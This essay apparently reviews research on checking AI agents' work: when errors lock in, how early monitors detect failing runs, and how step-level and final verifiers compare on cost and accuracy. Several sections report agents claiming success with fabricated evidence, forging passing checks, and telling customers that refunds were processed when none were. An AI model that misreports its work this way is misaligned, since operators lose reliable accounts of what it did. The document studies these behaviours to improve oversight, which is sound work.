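By step 6, which the annotators marked as lock-in, the agent had begun building the site in the wrong folder. It wrote every page over the next 16 steps and saw no error. At step 23 it tried to add the pages to the repository, and the version-control program Git returned an error because the folder was not a repository.

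Printing the name of the current folder after step 2 would have revealed the mistake and taken one extra step. Terminal-Bench's tests correctly failed the run, but only after the agent had built on the error for more than 20 steps.

"Lock-in" is a strong word for what happened at step 6, because the pages still existed at step 23 and copying them into the repository might have saved the run. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the label means only that nobody observed a recovery, not that recovery was impossible.

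### How far to trust the step numbers

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the chance of recovery directly. For 47 failed bug-fixing runs, they restored the agent's environment at many points and let the agent continue repeatedly from each one to see how often it succeeded. The median position of the largest fall in success rate was 28% of the way through the run. A median of six steps after that fall, they could say with 95% confidence that the agent's chance of success was below 15%. Like Zhao and colleagues' medians, these results suggest that many runs are lost early.

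The experiment also shows that the harmful step is hard to find by reading. Four AI judges read the traces and named the first mistake in each. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps they named, and only 7 of their 188 answers identified the step where it fell most. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 labeled steps tested. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, and no single step accounted for most of the loss.

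Rahman and colleagues likewise found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive error in every failed run, which probably makes some failures look more sudden than they were. Their annotators agreed closely on the timing, but both started from the same AI draft. Two people can also agree on a step that did no harm. The medians are therefore better evidence that trouble usually starts early than of exactly where it starts.

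### Recovery and waste

Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, and a recovery took a median of five steps. A checker that stopped every run at its first error would have cut the success rate from 34% to about 10%. This is good evidence against treating every error as a reason to intervene.

About 433 successful runs and 1,184 failed runs contained an error, so only about 27% of the runs with errors ended in success. The 71% figure is therefore not an agent's chance of recovering. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents solved 19% of terminal tasks, compared with 72% of software engineering tasks. They attribute the difference to feedback. A failing test can expose a software error that the agent missed, while agents on terminal tasks often notice a problem but don't get enough information to fix it. Premise 2 (self-recovery) is therefore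 weak for terminal tasks.

Whether agents respond to feedback also seems to matter. Successful and failed runs received error signals at similar rates (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal before lock-in in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. Timing may explain part of this gap, since many failed runs showed no sign of trouble until after lock-in.

Few agents stopped once a run was lost. Zhao and colleagues sorted failed runs by what the agent mostly did after lock-in:

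| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents kept working without making progress in 82% of lost runs. In the most wasteful of these runs, the agent had detected a problem but misdiagnosed it, so its repairs did not fix the real problem.

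Means, unlike medians, can be subtracted, so they give a rough estimate of the total waste. Failed runs lasted 42 steps on average and the decisive error came at step 11.9 on average, which leaves about 30 steps per run after the error. Over 1,184 runs, that is about 35,600 steps, more than half of the roughly 63,000 in the dataset. A perfect checker that stopped each failing run at its decisive error could have saved all of these steps.

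### What a monitor could see in time

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reliable agents need earlier validation and intervention, not just evaluation of the final outcome. They also tested whether a monitor could recognise a lost run while it was still in progress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run, without knowing how it ended, and judged whether the run had already passed lock-in. It made 2,659 judgments across 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

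When the monitor called a run lost, it was right 82% of the time, but it missed most lost runs. In one version it knew only the task's name, and in the other it also had the task's core requirements. The table shows the share of lost runs it recognised:

| Cause of the decisive error | Task name only | With core requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
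| Gap in capability | 12% | 30% |
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| All causes | 18.2% | 28.8% |

The monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median warning time was zero. This weakens the case for intervening, because a warning can't rescue a run if it comes after the last good chance to fix it. A late warning can still save the computation that would have followed. Even if the monitor had caught 28.8% of failures right at the decisive error, the saving would have been about 16% of all steps, assuming those runs were average in length. The true saving would be smaller, since most warnings came later and the monitor also costs money to run.

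A single check of the early part of a successful run raised a false alarm only 2% to 3% of the time, but the chance of a false alarm would grow with repeated checks.

The potential saving also shrinks as agents improve. Rahman and colleagues tested a trained verifier on newer runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a single attempt succeeded 81.8% of the time. By the early-stopping formula from the worked calculation, lowering the failure rate from 66% to 18% would cut the saving to just over a quarter of its previous size, other things being equal. Rahman and colleagues let every run finish and used the verifier to choose one of five attempts at each task, which raised success to 90.2%. As in the mathematics experiments, choosing among finished attempts relies on premise 5.

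### What more information would change

An operator could build a better monitor than Zhao and colleagues'. Theirs had no training for the job, and even the better-informed version was given only a task's core requirements. An operator can supply the full instructions, which should help most with errors that look reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the request, such as the airline agent's search for the 19th.

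A trained monitor for bug fixing provides similar evidence. When Wang and colleagues removed the issue description from the input of their early-stopping monitor, the share of failing runs it caught fell from 58.1% to 48.5%, at a setting meant to stop 15% of successful runs. Removing the details of recent steps lowered it more, to 44.9%. A monitor therefore needs both the request and a detailed view of the work.

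Training on past outcomes may help even more. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor on 24,077 Terminal-Bench runs, labeled only by whether they succeeded. The version that predicted eventual failure raised an alarm in 87.9% of failed test runs and 10.9% of successful ones. On average, 62% of a failed run remained at the first alarm, even with missed failures counted as zero.

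The monitor may have learned to recognise hard tasks, because every task in the test also appeared in training, with about 270 training runs per task on average. Huang and colleagues note that nobody has measured its performance on unseen tasks or agents. Such a monitor could still help with recurring requests, but someone with a new task should expect much less.

Huang and colleagues also used an untrained language model to judge whether a run would fail within the next three steps. It scored 0.107 on a scale where guessing would score about 0.07 and perfect ranking would score 1. A version of their trained monitor built to make the same prediction scored 0.556. Zhao and colleagues' low catch rate may therefore be due as much to using an untrained monitor as to the task itself.

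A monitor may find little early evidence of some failures, however much training it has. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) found that in failed dialogues and agent runs, only a small fraction of turns were highly relevant to the outcome, and these often came late. The decisive error can still come early. In the website example, the agent made the error at step 2, but its later steps looked like ordinary progress until Git rejected the folder.

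Agents can also do earlier validation themselves, without a separate monitor. Zhao and colleagues also recommend that agents confirm critical assumptions before building on them, which would have been enough in the website example. The advice is sensible, since false assumptions caused 30.7% of the decisive errors, more than any other cause. But the study didn't test it, and an agent may not recognise which of its assumptions need checking.

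### Hidden during the run or hidden at the end

An error can be hidden in two ways. Some errors go unnoticed while the agent works but are visible in the end state, like the website in the wrong folder. A final check catches these late, which wastes time and money. Other errors leave no trace in the end state, like the missing customer confirmation discussed under premise 4, so a final check misses them.

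Terminal-Bench's final tests caught all 1,184 failures in Zhao and colleagues' study, because the researchers counted a run as failed only when those tests rejected its end state. The study is strong evidence that final checks find errors late, but it can't show how often they miss errors altogether, since any run with an undetected error would be among the 610 successes.

A final check can catch errors of the first kind that the agent's own checks miss. In another run, Gemini had to create a shared folder at a particular location and set its access rules. It tried to use `sudo`, a program for running commands as an administrator, found that the program wasn't installed, and wrongly concluded that it lacked permission. It built the folder inside its own home directory instead, set the rules there and confirmed that they were in place. A test that looks at the requested location doesn't depend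 on the agent's false assumption and will reject the result.

Rahman and colleagues found that in 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Someone who reads only the end of a trace will therefore often miss the failure, even when a test of the end state would detect it.

Finding an error late mainly wastes resources, but only where premise 5 holds, as it does in Terminal-Bench's isolated containers. On a live server, building a website in the wrong folder could overwrite files that somebody needs.

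### Fabricated success

In 26% of failed runs, agents fabricated success by claiming results or completion and backing the claim with fake evidence. (The 15% in the earlier table counts only runs where this was the main behavior after lock-in.) In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to a run that was already lost. This makes an agent's report least reliable after the run is lost, when the operator most needs to know what happened.

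Agents also report success falsely without inventing evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database in simulated customer service. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. One told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database contained no record of it. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result, the rate was 3%. This suggests that independent verification discourages false claims, although the telecom tasks differed in other ways.

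In a second benchmark, agents working with email, payment and shopping apps recorded their own verdict in a database. Advani kept only runs that recorded a verdict, from agent designs that sometimes admitted failure. Among these runs, agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failures. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, so the rate may not apply to current agents, but the example shows that a status field the agent writes itself can be just as unreliable as its closing message.

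A final check must therefore look up the refund payment itself, or inspect the location requested for the shared folder. The 26% figure doesn't measure how well such checks catch fabrication, because it comes only from runs that the tests had already rejected. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, and some of their runs still counted as solved. This happened most often in open-ended, science-style tasks that had no automatic check to expose the fake.

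## Bug fixing: checking every step against checking the end

Premise 3 is that step checks add cost, delay and false alarms. The most direct measurement of the cost comes from bug fixing. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with checks at every step, at selected steps or after the run. The benchmark uses hidden tests to grade the finished patch.

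### Choosing instead of accepting or rejecting

In this study, "verification" means choosing among several candidates, rather than accepting or rejecting a single piece of work as a check usually does. During a run, the agent's model proposes several possible next actions, such as different commands or edits, and a verifier picks the one the agent carries out. For verification at the end, the agent works through the task three times, and a verifier picks one of the finished runs. This choice again relies on premise 5.

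In the selective version, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scores the action the agent proposes. The agent takes the action unless the score falls below a threshold. If it does, the agent's model writes two more candidates, and the small model scores all three and picks the best.

To train the small model, Zou and colleagues collected 500 successful runs by two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, they had weaker and stronger models suggest alternative actions, then ran each one to see what it returned. GPT-5.6 scored the alternatives using these results, and the small model learned to predict the scores without seeing the results. The best-performing version writes a checklist for the proposed action before scoring it.

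### What the extra candidates cost

Let x be the cost of the text that the agent's model reads during an ordinary run, and y the cost of the text it writes. Reading usually costs more, because the model goes back over a growing history at every step. Choosing among n finished runs costs

n(x + y) + V

where V is the cost of the chooser. Choosing among n actions at a share c of the steps costs about

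(1 − z) × {x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy)} + G

The term starting with x covers the agent's reading. Extra candidates at the same step share one history, so the provider charges only a fraction α of the normal price for reading it again. The term starting with y covers writing the candidates, and c(x + βy) covers the verifier's reading and writing. Good choices may shorten the run by a fraction z. G is the cost of deciding which steps to check.

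Zou and colleagues give an example in which x is four times y, α is 0.2 and β is 2. If an ordinary run costs 1, choosing among three actions at every step costs 2.92 when the run has the same number of steps. The run would have to be 66% shorter to break even, or 42% shorter if the verifier cost nothing. The largest reductions they observed were 17% with one agent model and 19% with the other. If the agent compares candidates at only 5% of steps and the verifier is free, a reduction of about 3% is enough to break even.

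The formula also shows why a false alarm does little harm here. At these prices, two unnecessary candidates cost about 0.7 times as much as one step, and checking them takes some of the verifier's time. By contrast, a monitor that wrongly stops a run discards everything the agent has done.

### Three times the cost for no clear gain

The agents ran on MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two models from Chinese companies. Costs are multiples of an ordinary run with the same model.

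| Who chooses, and when | MiniMax: solved | MiniMax: cost | DeepSeek: solved | DeepSeek: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.47% | 1.00 | 72.60% | 1.00 |
| Agent's own model, at every step | 75.27% | 3.35 | 72.67% | 3.99 |
| Small untrained model, at every step | 76.40% | 2.26 | 72.53% | 2.03 |
| Small trained model, at about 3.5% of steps | 77.20% | 1.09 | 74.27% | 1.13 |
| Agent's own model, among three finished runs | 75.85% | 3.50 | 74.30% | 4.19 |
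| Perfect chooser, among three finished runs | 82.20% | 3.00 | 80.60% | 3.00 |

Premise 3 is right about checking every step with a large model, which more than tripled the cost without changing the success rate. Checking shortened the MiniMax runs from 46 steps to 39, but the agent's model had to write and compare three candidates for each step. The measured cost is also higher than the formula suggests. With the example prices and the 17% reduction, the formula gives 2.42, compared with the measured 3.35. A likely reason is that the formula applies the full reading price to an ordinary run, while in practice ordinary runs get the discount too, which makes the extra work more expensive by comparison.

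The differences in success rate need more caution. The best MiniMax result is 1.73 points above the baseline, or about nine tasks in 500, and the baseline itself has a spread of 1.40 points. Zou and colleagues also chose the MiniMax threshold using 202 of the same 500 tasks. The DeepSeek result is more convincing, because they used one fixed threshold without tuning it and still gained 1.67 points over a baseline with a spread of only 0.53. They tried four versions of the small verifier on each model, and all eight results beat the baseline. (The eight aren't independent, since each set of four shares one baseline.)

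The results don't support checking only at the end. The "no verifier" row has no check at all before delivery, so the nearest thing to a final check is choosing among three finished runs. With MiniMax, this gained 0.38 points for three and a half times the cost. With DeepSeek, it matched the selective step checks almost exactly, but cost 4.19 times as much as an ordinary run, compared with 1.13 times for the step checks.

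The figure of about 3.5% of steps counts only those at which the agent's proposal had to compete with alternatives. The small model scored the proposal at every step, so by the definition used for agents this is a step check on every step, though it rarely changes anything. Zou and colleagues count the small model's work as free because they run it on their own hardware. If it instead cost a twentieth as much per unit of text as the agent's model, the best version, which reads the history twice for each proposal (once for the checklist and once for the score), would add 2 × 0.8/20 = 0.08 to the cost of a run at the example prices. That would nearly double the overhead of 9%, but the total would still be far below 3.35.

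Whether the extra success is worth the extra computation depends on the value of a solved task. Without a verifier, MiniMax uses 1.33 runs' worth of computation per solved task. Each additional task that the selective checks solve takes 0.09/0.0173, or about 5.2 runs. With DeepSeek the figure is 7.8, while each additional task solved by choosing among finished runs takes about 188.

### What a better final check would be worth

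The chooser solved 75.85% of the tasks by picking from three MiniMax runs. A perfect chooser would have solved 82.20% from the same runs, so the actual one sometimes passed over a correct patch. It achieved 6% of the possible gain with MiniMax and 21% with DeepSeek.

The method behind that chooser comes from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026). A model that grades two long runs on a coarse scale often gives both the same score, as it did in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. Kwok and colleagues therefore average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This removed the ties, but when one run had succeeded and the other had failed, the method still scored the failed run higher more than a fifth of the time.

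In their own test on SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues took one run from each of three models and used a fourth model to choose among them. The three models averaged 76.1%, the chosen runs reached 78.2%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 84.4%, so the fourth model captured about a quarter of the possible gain. But the best of the three models scored 76.8% alone, so an operator who used just that model would have given up only 1.4 points and paid for one run instead of three.

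A perfect final check would need fewer runs than the 3.00 in the table. Choosing among patches requires all three runs, but an operator whose check could recognise a correct patch without comparing it with others would stop at the first success. With MiniMax, 24.5% of tasks would need a second run and between 17.8% and 24.5% a third, so the average would be 1.42 to 1.49 runs per task for the same 82.20% solved. Each additional solved task would then take six or seven extra runs, not much more than with the selective step checks, and the final check would add nearly four times as many solved tasks.

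So premise 1 matters more here than premise 3. If the operator has a near-perfect test, retrying until a patch passes beats everything else in the table. A live bug usually has no such test, so the operator has to rely on a chooser that captures a small part of the gain.

### Which steps are worth checking

Before training the small verifier, Zou and colleagues ran a pilot in which MiniMax chose among its own actions at different points in the run. With five candidates at each checked step, they got these results:

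| Steps checked | Share of steps | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Closing steps | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that it matters which steps an agent checks. This is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. Each row except the baseline is a single run through the 500 tasks, and the whole range, from 75.0% to 76.6%, is a difference of eight tasks. The costs for the four phases also leave out Qwen3.5-27B, a separate model that had to follow the run and label each step's phase. The cost of checking every step is uncertain too, since it was 2.16 in a pilot version with three candidates and 3.35 in the main experiment.

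The closing steps are the ones where the agent declares the work finished or wraps it up. A check at this stage comes almost as late as a final check, but the agent can still act on the result, for example by running one more test instead of submitting.

One task from Astropy, an astronomy library, shows what can go wrong at that point. In four runs, MiniMax found and corrected the fault in the code that interprets units of measurement, then regenerated a file that this code depends on. The examples from the bug report then worked in all four. In two runs, the agent delivered the regenerated file with the patch and solved the task. In the other two, it restored the old file or left the new one out while tidying up, and the patch failed. A step check on the tidying could have prevented this, as could a final check that tested the delivered patch rather than the agent's working folder.

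Varying the verifier's threshold gives better evidence that more checks can do harm. On the 202 tasks used for tuning, where outcomes varied more, Zou and colleagues took one trained verifier and changed only how often it requested alternatives. The agent solved 72.28% of the tasks when the verifier requested them at 0.47% of steps and 67.16% when it did so at every step, slightly below the 68.48% solved without a verifier. These figures are noisy, with a baseline spread of 3.48 points, but the decline fits an explanation that Zou and colleagues offer. The verifier was trained on clearly different alternatives written by several models. In use, all the candidates come from one model and may be nearly the same, so choosing among them at every step adds many close calls that the verifier isn't good at.

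It can also be hard to say what a good step is. Zou and colleagues describe a bug in Cookiecutter, a program that creates new projects from templates. The program mistook some addresses for Git repositories when they belonged to Mercurial, another version-control system. A model had to choose among five possible next actions, and its choice depended on what it was given:

- With only the proposed commands, it chose a rewrite that would treat malformed addresses as Git repositories.
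- With the commands' output as well, it chose a rewrite that would reject valid GitHub addresses.
- With the output and a checklist, it chose to run the two addresses from the bug report again.

Zou and colleagues treat the last choice as the right one because it is safe, unlike the rewrites. But the agent had already run those two addresses and seen the wrong answer, so repeating the test would have made no progress. The project's existing tests covered both malformed addresses and GitHub addresses. If the agent had made either rewrite and then run those tests, it would have seen the fault and could have repaired it, so the wrong step need not have done much harm.

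### When the agent knows about the verifier

Success fell most when the agent was told about the check. In two pilot runs, the agent knew that a verifier would choose among its proposed actions and was instructed to propose varied alternatives. It solved 70.2% of the tasks with three alternatives per step and 69.2% with five, compared with 75.5% without a verifier. Each run solved at least 26 fewer tasks than the baseline, a drop well outside the baseline's spread, even for single runs.

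To see what had changed, Zou and colleagues sorted the steps into phases such as exploring and fixing, then compared them with ordinary runs at the same relative point. When the agent didn't know about the verifier, more than 93% of steps matched the phase of ordinary runs throughout. When it knew, agreement dropped to between 83% and 86% from 10% to 40% of the way through the run, when an agent normally moves from understanding the bug to fixing it. With three alternatives, the runs were also a third shorter.

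Zou and colleagues think the agent did worse because having to invent alternatives disrupted its exploring and repairing. Their test can't separate this effect from that of knowing about the verifier, because they introduced both at once. Either way, a step check can make the agent's work worse, and the price per token doesn't reflect that harm. An operator can avoid this loss by sampling the alternatives in the background, as the other versions did.

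### Waiting for the verdict

Step checks also take time, because the agent must wait for each verdict before acting. *Sherlock*, the study that measured a 53.2-fold cost increase from a single verifier on coding problems, also found that a verifier could multiply waiting time by up to 28.9 on instruction-following tasks. Both figures are worst cases. The verification methods included having models debate an answer, sampling several answers and taking the majority, and asking a much larger model for criticism. The answers came from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on short problems, so the baseline was small and even a few extra calls multiplied it many times. For a long bug-fixing run, the factors of three to four in Zou and colleagues' experiments are a better guide to cost.

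More checking didn't always give better answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, having a judge model pick from several answers raised accuracy from 60.8% to 76.2%. On a set of tool-use tasks, having the same judge write a new answer from several old ones cut accuracy from 65.8% to 39.7%, apparently because the judge ignored the required format. Having it pick one of the existing answers on those tasks raised accuracy to 71.4%.

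*Sherlock* argues that checking only the last part of a workflow wastes computation and misses the chance to correct errors early. Its experiments only partly support this. The researchers planted faults in more than 100 workflows, one part at a time, by changing the part's instructions, removing context or replacing its output. Faults in the last part did the most damage to the final result, because nothing came after it to correct them. Faults in the first part did the next most damage, since a misread instruction affects everything that follows. Faults in the middle mattered least, because later parts often repaired them.

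Under the resulting policy, an operator who can make only one check should use it on the last part. A second check should go to the first part, to confirm that the system has interpreted the request correctly, and any further checks should go to the middle parts that combine the most inputs.

The system also reduces the delay by starting later parts while a verifier is still checking an earlier one. If the verifier's revision differs too much from the original output, the system discards the later work and repeats it. Starting early reduced the average time to a fully verified result by 22% to 49% on three benchmarks, but it wastes some work. If the verifier changes 30% of outputs, and three later parts that each took one unit of work have already run, the expected waste is 0.9 units per check. The method also depends on premise 5.

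### Where choosing at every step helped

The strongest evidence against premise 3 comes from Kwok and colleagues, who let a verifier choose among an agent's possible actions at every step. On TauBench, the customer-service tasks of Yao and colleagues, success rose from 48.7% with one action per step to 54.0% with three and 55.7% with nine. On Terminal-Bench, success rose from 49.8% to 54.3%. These gains are several times larger than any gain from a real verifier in Zou and colleagues' main experiment.

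The two settings differ in ways that could explain this. Kwok and colleagues' agents failed about half their tasks, while MiniMax failed a quarter, so there were more failing runs to rescue and fewer successful ones to spoil. Kwok and colleagues' scoring method also makes finer distinctions between similar candidates, which Zou and colleagues' trained verifier seemed to struggle with. A customer service agent often can't undo cancelling the wrong booking or giving a customer false information, whereas a bug-fixing agent can edit the file again. None of the experiments isolates any of these differences.

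Kwok and colleagues compare their method's computation with that of another verifier, which needed three times as much, but not with that of an agent working without a verifier. Zou and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of the added cost. At their example prices, generating nine candidates at every step would multiply the cost of a run by 3.9, enough to pay for almost four complete attempts. This estimate leaves out the cost of scoring the candidates and assumes that the run gets no shorter.

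Choosing among complete attempts might work better where premise 5 holds. In another experiment, on a version of Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues collected 20 finished runs per task and compared every pair to choose the best. This raised success from 52.6% to 67.4%, a gain of almost 15 points, compared with 4.5 for choosing at each step. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because the agents were different and 20 runs take a lot of compute. Where premise 5 fails, as with live bookings, only choosing at each step is possible, because it needs just one run.

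## Reports, refunds and web tasks: final checks made by a model

Refunds, bookings on other companies' websites and market reports usually lack the tests that software projects often have, so an operator who wants a final check has to ask a person or a language model to judge the work. If a model does the judging, premise 1, that someone can check the result reliably and with little effort, depends on how much of the result the model has access to and how readily it approves.

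### A verifier that reads only the conversation

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a very cheap version on simulated retail customer service, where agents handle refunds, exchanges and changes to orders. After the agent stops, the same model reads at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and decides whether the task is complete. It can't look in the database. The benchmark's own grader knows the right outcome, so it's possible to see how good the verdicts were in 229 runs:

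| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 16 | 83 | 99 |
| Let through | 76 | 54 | 130 |
| Total | 92 | 137 | 229 |

The verifier rejected 61% of the wrong runs and 17% of the right ones. Of the 130 runs it accepted, 54 (42%) were wrong, compared with 60% of all runs.

Zhang and colleagues report that the false-pass rate fell from 57.2% to 21.0%. The 21.0% looks much better than 42% because they count only wrong runs in which the agent also claimed completion, which they infer from how the run ended, and divide by all 229 runs. Six of the 54 wrong runs ended without such a claim, so the verifier never reviewed them. That leaves 48 of 229, or 21.0%. Before the verifier's rejections, there were 48 + 83 = 131 such runs, or 57.2%.

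A verifier that rejected every run would score 0% on this measure. Someone deciding whether to rely on an accepted refund needs to know what share of accepted runs are wrong. That share is at least 48 out of 124, or 39%, even after leaving out the six runs without a claim.

This share depends on the agent as well as the verifier. With this agent, the verifier would have to catch about 97% of wrong runs to bring the 42% down to 5%. With an agent that was right 90% of the time, the same verifier would get there with its existing error rates. But about 16 of every 22 rejections would then be false alarms, compared with 16 of 99 in the experiment. (A better agent's mistakes might also be harder to spot, so the error rates might not stay the same.)

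The check added less than one cent per run. To decide whether that is worth paying, Zhang and colleagues value any addition to an agent as

V × (gain in success rate) + L × (fall in false-pass rate) − added cost

where V is the value of a success and L is the loss from a false pass. The verifier changes no outcomes, so its first term is zero. For tasks that change customer records, it is worth $0.96 per run if a false pass costs $2, and $96.75 if it costs $200. Giving the agent a plan written in advance for each task is worth $1.97 and $35.13 respectively. At low stakes, helping the agent succeed is therefore a better investment than checking it.

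The formula leaves out the cost of withholding 17% of the right results. It also assumes that rejecting a wrong result avoids the loss. As with premise 5, the problem is that the verifier runs after the agent has acted, so rejecting the result does not reverse a refund the agent has already paid.

In a small pilot on airline tasks, the verifier again rejected 61% of wrong runs, but it also rejected 7 of the 17 correct ones. Sixteen of the 26 runs it accepted were wrong.

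### A verifier that inspects the application

The retail verifier might have done better with access to the database. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a verifier that can examine the phone or computer after the agent has finished.

Suppose the task is to save a note in an unfamiliar app. VeriCUA first finds out which apps are installed, where they keep their files and how their databases are organised. It then lists requirements based on the instruction, for example that a note with the requested text exists. It uses what it learned about the app to decide where to look, but not to add requirements. It checks each requirement by taking screenshots, reading files or querying databases, and decides what to examine next based on what it has found.

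VeriCUA counts a requirement as met only if stored data, such as a file or database record, confirms it, and as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it. It can use the agent's own report to decide where to look, but not as confirmation. If a necessary requirement remains unsettled and none has failed, VeriCUA abstains from a verdict.

Sun and colleagues compared it with a plain visual judge that uses the same model but sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. They ran the comparison on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and tasks in scientific software (ScienceBoard). An abstention counts as not accepting the run.

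| Tasks and checker | Wrong runs accepted | Right runs not accepted | Wrong share of accepted runs | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, visual judge | 15.4% | 30.3% | 20.7% | 0% |
| AndroidWorld, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 12.1% | 9.4% | 18% |
| OSWorld, visual judge | 27.9% | 25.0% | 31.8% | 0% |
| OSWorld, VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% | 19.7% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard, visual judge | 24.8% | 40.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
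| ScienceBoard, VeriCUA | 5.4% | 40.0% | 22.6% | 30% |

On ScienceBoard, the two checkers each accepted 24 of the 40 correct runs, but the visual judge also accepted 32 wrong ones, while VeriCUA accepted only 7. More than a fifth of the runs VeriCUA accepted were still wrong, because the agent succeeded in only 24% of its attempts.

Access to stored data accounts for much of VeriCUA's performance. On AndroidWorld, it reached a verdict in 45% of runs when it could inspect only the screen and in 82% when it could also read files and databases. It accepted three wrong runs in both versions. In one task, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The visual judge passed the run, but the phone's media records showed the extra clips.

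Another checker in the comparison had full access to the device but wrote a test script for each task without first inspecting the app. On ScienceBoard it accepted 21.7% of wrong runs, partly because such scripts can look for data where the software doesn't store it.

When a verifier abstains, someone else may have to judge the run. The published rates imply that VeriCUA left 79 of the 361 OSWorld runs undecided, of which 42 were right and 37 wrong. It rejected only about 4 right runs, so nearly all the right runs it failed to accept were undecided. If a person judged all 79 correctly, the operator would get 156 of the 160 right results, along with 28 wrong ones that VeriCUA had accepted. The wrong ones would make up 15% of the results. A developer who uses the verdicts as training rewards can discard undecided runs, but if a customer is waiting for an answer, a person has to check them.

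Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of those 28 false passes to mistakes by the benchmark's official grader rather than VeriCUA. If they are right, VeriCUA's false-pass rate on OSWorld would fall to about 5%. The same mistakes probably make the visual judge look worse than it is.

A VeriCUA check on AndroidWorld took 97 seconds and about 39,000 tokens. When VeriCUA has only a recording of the run, it uses between 150,000 and 378,000 tokens and its advantage is smaller. On 1,019 human-labeled recordings, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model using another judge's instructions. On the 284 hardest runs, VeriCUA scored 70.4% and the single call scored 57.0%. But a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% on the hard runs and 89.7% overall. If an operator has only recordings, a better model may therefore help more than a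 more elaborate procedure.

### Is it easier to judge the outcome or the process?

A verifier has to be measured against some standard, and people don't always agree on whether an agent did well. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had at least two annotators judge each of 106 web runs twice, once for the outcome and once for the process. The outcome is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and the process is how well the agent carried it out, allowing for obstacles it couldn't control. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page it has no password for can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

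Annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 runs and the process of 29. Rosset and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, human annotators agreed with each other at 0.57 on outcome and 0.45 on process. The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built agreed with people about as well, at 0.58 on outcome and 0.43 on process.

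This favours final checks, because a checker can't be very reliable if people don't agree on what it should find. But the evidence is limited, because the difference between annotators amounts to seven runs, and "how well did the agent work?" is much vaguer than the questions used in most step checks. People may agree more readily on whether the airline's agent got the traveller's consent before paying.

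The study doesn't support checking only the end state, either. To judge the outcome, its verifier goes through every screenshot from the run and picks the most relevant ones for each requirement. This makes it a trace audit, though its verdict is on the result. In one run, an agent asked to report an image-captioning model's performance gave an improvement of 6.2% on a standard measure, but a page it had opened earlier gave 2.8%. A grader with only the final report would have had to find and open the source to notice the error.

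This thoroughness kept false passes low, at 1% in an in-house set of 140 runs and 8% in the 106 web runs. But the verifier rejected about a third of the successful runs in both sets, and checking a typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls. The agent in the web runs was a small model that rarely succeeded, so the published scores imply that more than a third of the results the verifier accepted there were wrong.

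Some of the disagreements came from annotators' mistakes. After reading the verifier's reasons, annotators changed 34 of their judgments of the outcome, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had given an agent credit for finding a list of neighbourhood maps, then realised that the agent had never passed the list on to the user. But a detailed explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, so the changes don't prove that the verifier was right in every case.

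### Checking sooner or judging better

An older study, *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025), compared checks during a run with checks at the end, using verifiers whose feedback the agent could act on. It first documented *agreement bias*, the tendency of models to approve flawed work and find reasons for doing so. In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The verifier approved the run even though the agent had put a product in the basket without comparing prices and stopped without checking out.

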